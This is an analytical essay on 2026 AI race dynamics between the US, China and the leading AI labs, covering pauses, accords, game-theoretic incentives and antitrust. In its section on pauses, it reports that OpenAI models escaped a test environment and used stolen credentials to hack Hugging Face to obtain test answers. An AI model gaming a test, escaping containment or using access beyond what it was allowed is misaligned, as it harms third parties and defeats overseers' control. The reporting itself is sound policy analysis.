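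Before the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The exchange could be the most useful part, because a treaty limiting dangerous systems would require both countries to agree on how to recognise them. They could start working on that long before they were ready to sign.

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The agreement extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that people rather than AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work. A country could keep the agreement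 and still build superintelligence as fast as possible, and Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

Trump and Xi disagreed about rules for AI in general. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

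### The call for a global framework

Four days after the Shenzhen meeting, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mostly urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries.

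The next day, Guterres gave the Security Council more detail, calling for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Xinhua is the Chinese government's news agency, and Beijing has reason to publicise a proposal that Washington is likely to resist, but The Brussels Times reports the same call for a framework and oversight.

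A framework without the United States wouldn't remove much of the incentive to race, since the leading developers are American. It might still produce tests and inspection methods that the United States and China could adopt later. Smaller countries have good reason to work on these, because a catastrophe would hit them too and they have almost no chance of winning the race.

### When people play the two states

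Role-play exercises are another way to study how governments might behave. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Players act as governments and technology companies, decide what to develop, and negotiate while AI grows more powerful.

The people who ran the games saw races make the simulated world less stable, and came to think international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but many were fragile. Theft of AI technology and the difficulty of making companies serve national goals both mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the direction of a game.

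The finding that players often make agreements is weak evidence against the view that states will inevitably race to the end. The findings are patterns the organisers noticed, not results of a controlled experiment, and the organisers also wrote the rules that determined how dangerous AI was. Players who give up the lead also lose nothing outside the game, whereas a president might lose an election.

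Later exercises have also informed forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 of them for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which the United States and China race to build AGI. The exercises show that people who know the subject can find such a race plausible when they act it out, but not how likely one is, because the players start from the assumption that the two countries are rivals in AI.

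### Which conditions for a race incentive hold

Whether or not the two states are racing now, they may have an incentive to, depending partly on how dangerous each thinks AI is. If American leaders put the chance of catastrophe at only a few percent, then in the simple two-player model they have a reason to race whatever China does. Trump's statements suggest that his estimate is at least that low. If Xi means what he says about control, China may be in a stag hunt, in which it would rather hold back if the United States did too. But it has little reason to expect restraint from a president who refuses to add guardrails.

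China's incentive also depends on its chance of coming first. Suppose the United States is already racing and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. If China joins in, both sides cut more corners and the chance rises to 25 percent. As before, a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe −9. The table shows how likely China must be to win before joining is worthwhile:

| How bad a safe American win is for China | Chance of coming first that China needs |
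|---|---|
| 0 (no worse than if nobody built it) | 60% |
| −1 | 27% |
| −4 | 7% |
| −9 (as bad as a catastrophe) | Any chance at all |

In the second row, for example, staying out is worth (0.8 × −1) − (0.2 × 9) = −2.6. Joining is worth about the same if the chance of winning is 27 percent. If China's joining didn't add to the danger, any chance of winning would be enough to make joining worthwhile in every row.

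American chip controls can therefore weaken China's incentive to race by reducing its chance of coming first, but they may also strengthen it by convincing Beijing that America would use a victory to keep China down permanently. Suppose controls cut China's chance from 30 to 15 percent but also moved it from the second row to the third. China would then have a stronger reason to race. Talk of a race with a permanent winner may also convince Beijing of this, and it doesn't slow China down.

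It's harder to say whether either state believes the winner would gain a decisive advantage. American officials often talk as if they do, but selling H200 chips to China suggests otherwise. Chinese leaders rarely talk that way in public, and they plan for a contest that lasts decades. If both governments privately expect the loser to catch up, neither has much reason to accept a serious risk of catastrophe for a few months' lead. But neither can see what the other expects, and they have not agreed on a way to check what happens in each other's data centres.

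## Whether the leading AI companies are racing

The American government leaves the pursuit of superintelligence to companies, so the pace depends mostly on them. In 2026, their leaders began asking for a slowdown, while the companies continued to release better models every few months.

### What the companies said

In a report published on 4 June about AI that builds its own successors, Anthropic said that slowing the technology down would probably be good if there were an effective way to do it. That would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that this is hard because whoever continues while the others pause "could inherit the lead". Goldstein also points out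 that the report's analysis never mentions China.

On 28 July, employees of several rival companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a joint statement. It asks the American government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", so that people could control the speed of progress once AI does the research. It doesn't ask any company to slow down now. It says companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

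By that evening 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). A rough count in thezvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* suggests that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's, and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. SpaceXAI was notably absent.

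Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress became fast enough. Nate Soares thought the statement was too mild. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 to 20 percent or a 90 percent chance of disaster, somebody would close it immediately. thezvi replied that the statement got so many signatures because its wording was vague.

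The language became stronger in September. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands how serious the stakes are. He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

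On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet. He made three proposals:

- Frontier companies should give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- With help from democratic governments, the companies should agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
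- Democracies should seek agreements with authoritarian governments. A ban on uses such as making biological weapons would be easiest, testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI would be hardest of all.

His rivals agreed within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on "the need to pace the frontier" in almost the same words. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

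Amodei also argued that democracies shouldn't give up more time than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would then pull ahead. If American companies went at half speed while Chinese ones kept going at full speed, a three-month lead would last six months and an eight-month lead would last 16. Either lead would last longer if Chinese developers depended on copying American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected even a temporary halt, saying that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

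### The critics' case

Some critics think the companies want protection from competitors. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of trying to frighten the government into adopting rules that only Anthropic could easily meet (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that the September essay made the case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

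Amodei had already answered Sacks in August. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, for example by exempting firms with low revenue or small training budgets. This is a good answer for small American companies. Slowing the frontier would also help followers catch up, which a leader that cared only about its position would have little reason to want. But Anthropic also wants the government to keep advanced chips from China and to crack down on distillation. Those measures would hold back the developers of the best open-weight models, so the critics have a stronger case there.

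In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous and is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. In the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei is "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He also rejects Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank examiners, because a bank that ignores its examiners faces serious government penalties.

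Other critics ask why companies need the government to stop them when they could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) says this complaint about the July statement has merit. After Amodei's essay, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would show the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop".

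The companies reply that a laboratory that stops alone loses ground to less careful ones. Gan's model partly supports this, since one laboratory that almost stops achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. But a quarter is still a lot, and the fear of losing ground doesn't explain why a company would oppose rules that also bind its rivals. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, points out that OpenAI tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that wanted to slow down but feared its competitors should have welcomed those proposals, unless it thought they were badly designed.

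### Pauses and restricted releases

Companies held back several times in 2026. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview for about nine weeks, until it released the comparable Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. So Anthropic had a real reason for caution. Although it restricted access to Mythos, it didn't say that it was stopping work on its next model.

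In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI responded with its first pause, which stopped parts of its training for two weeks. Some of its largest training runs were still on hold when it gave details on 18 August. It said it was also responding to GPT-6 Astra, which posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's own rules. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

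In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's commercial work continued during the pause, and on 29 September it presented a range of new products, including a personal assistant that works more independently, as Basu reported.

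| What the company held back | Cause | Length | Did rivals slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general access to Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | About 9 weeks | No known slowdown |
| OpenAI: parts of its training | Break-in at Hugging Face; Astra's hacking ability | 2 weeks, longer for some large runs | No; SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.6 by 12 August |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | No known slowdown |

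In all three cases, a company reacted to something its own models had done or could do. None of the pauses was part of an agreement, and none was long compared with the gaps between competitors. In October the leading American laboratories were roughly six weeks apart, so 11 days was about a quarter of the gap. These cases show that a company can stop briefly without losing its place, but not that it would stop for six months.

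The US government restricted two rival companies at around the same time. In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models, and Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan. These orders affected who could use the models rather than how fast the companies developed the next ones, but they show that the government can restrain more than one company.

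### Signs of racing

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, about eight weeks after Amodei's essay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, less than 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Frequent releases are weak evidence of racing, because a company can release many small improvements to please its customers. How fast the models improve is better evidence.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research, and concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it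 could help other developers speed up.

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in its amended filing to sell shares that it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

An AI company can get faster without trying harder, because better AI makes its researchers more productive. But a company that wanted safety work to keep up would have to use some of that gain to take more time over each model. We can't tell from METR's finding whether Anthropic has begun to do this since September, because the models it had in October were largely the result of earlier decisions.

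The acceleration extends beyond Anthropic. METR also measures the length of tasks that an AI can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year.

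The companies are also bringing in enormous sums. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August, up from $47 billion in May. In its leaked share prospectus, the company described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman postponed OpenAI's own share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". That is a bigger sacrifice than agreeing with an essay, but the new private money would still help OpenAI go faster.

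Both companies have also loosened their safety commitments because of competition. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a more capable system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors went ahead. In September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

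The leading companies mostly behave as if they are racing, with brief pauses when something goes wrong. It's less clear that they are racing to AGI in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's strict sense, because a company that mainly wanted customers and investors would do many of the same things.

### Two agreements that don't limit speed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is the nearest thing to a common American policy. The signers were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

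1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people running the controls and hears from both sets of auditors.

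The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), the accord doesn't limit how fast they may develop AI and has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei called the accord "a start".

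The controls could still prevent some accidents. An outside evaluator might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was too weak before two models escaped from it. But as Gan's model suggests, audits don't change the reward for arriving first.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alerts could help a company check its own systems for a fault that a competitor has just found, but the company wouldn't learn from them whether that competitor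 had slowed down.

### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement between AI companies to slow down might be illegal. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more or get less. A company may slow down on its own for any reason, but if five companies promise each other to release weaker models than they could, a court might treat them as a cartel, even if they did it for safety.

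Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Executives can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything, and it would be hard to show that the companies have slowed down. But the lawsuit may still make the companies more careful about discussing their plans with each other, and they would need to discuss those plans before they could trust each other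 to slow down.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Competitors allowed to discuss how fast to develop AI could also use their meetings to discuss prices or to keep out new companies. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could specify which safety information companies may share, without allowing them to coordinate on everything else.

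Antitrust law helps explain why the leading AI companies have no private agreement on how fast to develop AI. Congress could avoid most of the antitrust problem by setting the pace itself, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. Antitrust law therefore doesn't explain why any of them would oppose a public rule, nor does it explain why none has slowed down on its own for long.

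### Which explanation fits

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the companies' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but any company that slows alone could lose. That is also true of a stag hunt, but in a stag hunt a company would slow down if it were certain that the others had, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would still keep racing.

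Amodei's estimate of the danger suggests a stag hunt. Suppose again that a safe win is worth 1, defeat −1 and a catastrophe −9. If we treat his 25 percent as the chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth −1.5, so it is better if everyone pauses. Against one rival, Anthropic should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 33 percent likely to pause too.

Anthropic has at least four large American rivals, though, and one that keeps racing could be enough to undermine the pause. If the four decide independently and are equally likely to pause, the chance that all of them do reaches 33 percent only when each is about 76 percent likely to pause. If three are 95 percent likely and the fourth is only 30 percent likely, the chance that all four pause is 26 percent, and Anthropic should keep racing. Anthropic has reason to doubt that some of them would pause. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was calling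 for faster American innovation in August, and SpaceXAI's staff were missing from the July statement. Chinese developers make the problem harder.

A lack of assurance doesn't explain OpenAI's two pauses, however, because it stopped without any sign that its rivals would stop and started again without any promise from them. It seems to have been reacting to what its own models had done, stopping when it thought they were dangerous and resuming when it thought it had better controls. If so, it goes fast the rest of the time partly because it thinks that its current models are safe enough and that a general slowdown will be needed only later. OpenAI said nearly this when it endorsed the July statement.

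Disagreement about the danger, especially about how soon it will arrive, is therefore the explanation that best fits the companies' conduct. Some people working on frontier AI think developers should slow down now, others think they should slow down later, and the Trump administration doubts that they will ever need to. The disagreement also means that the most worried companies can't count on less worried rivals to stop when they do.

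A company's confidence in itself may give it another reason to continue. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on "the choices made by the people who build it". He uses this to argue for careful development and good laws. But a developer who believes this and thinks its own choices are better than its rivals' also has an extra reason to build advanced AI first, which Tan calls a saviour premium.

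A prisoner's dilemma remains possible. A company that intended to break any agreement would have good reason to sound cooperative, particularly while it was selling shares or trying to avoid stricter laws. The companies' behaviour would reveal more if regulators approved an agreement on speed and evaluators could promptly confirm that every company was complying. Companies in a stag hunt would then slow down, while those in a prisoner's dilemma would look for ways to cheat. Those that thought the danger was still distant would say it was too early to slow down.
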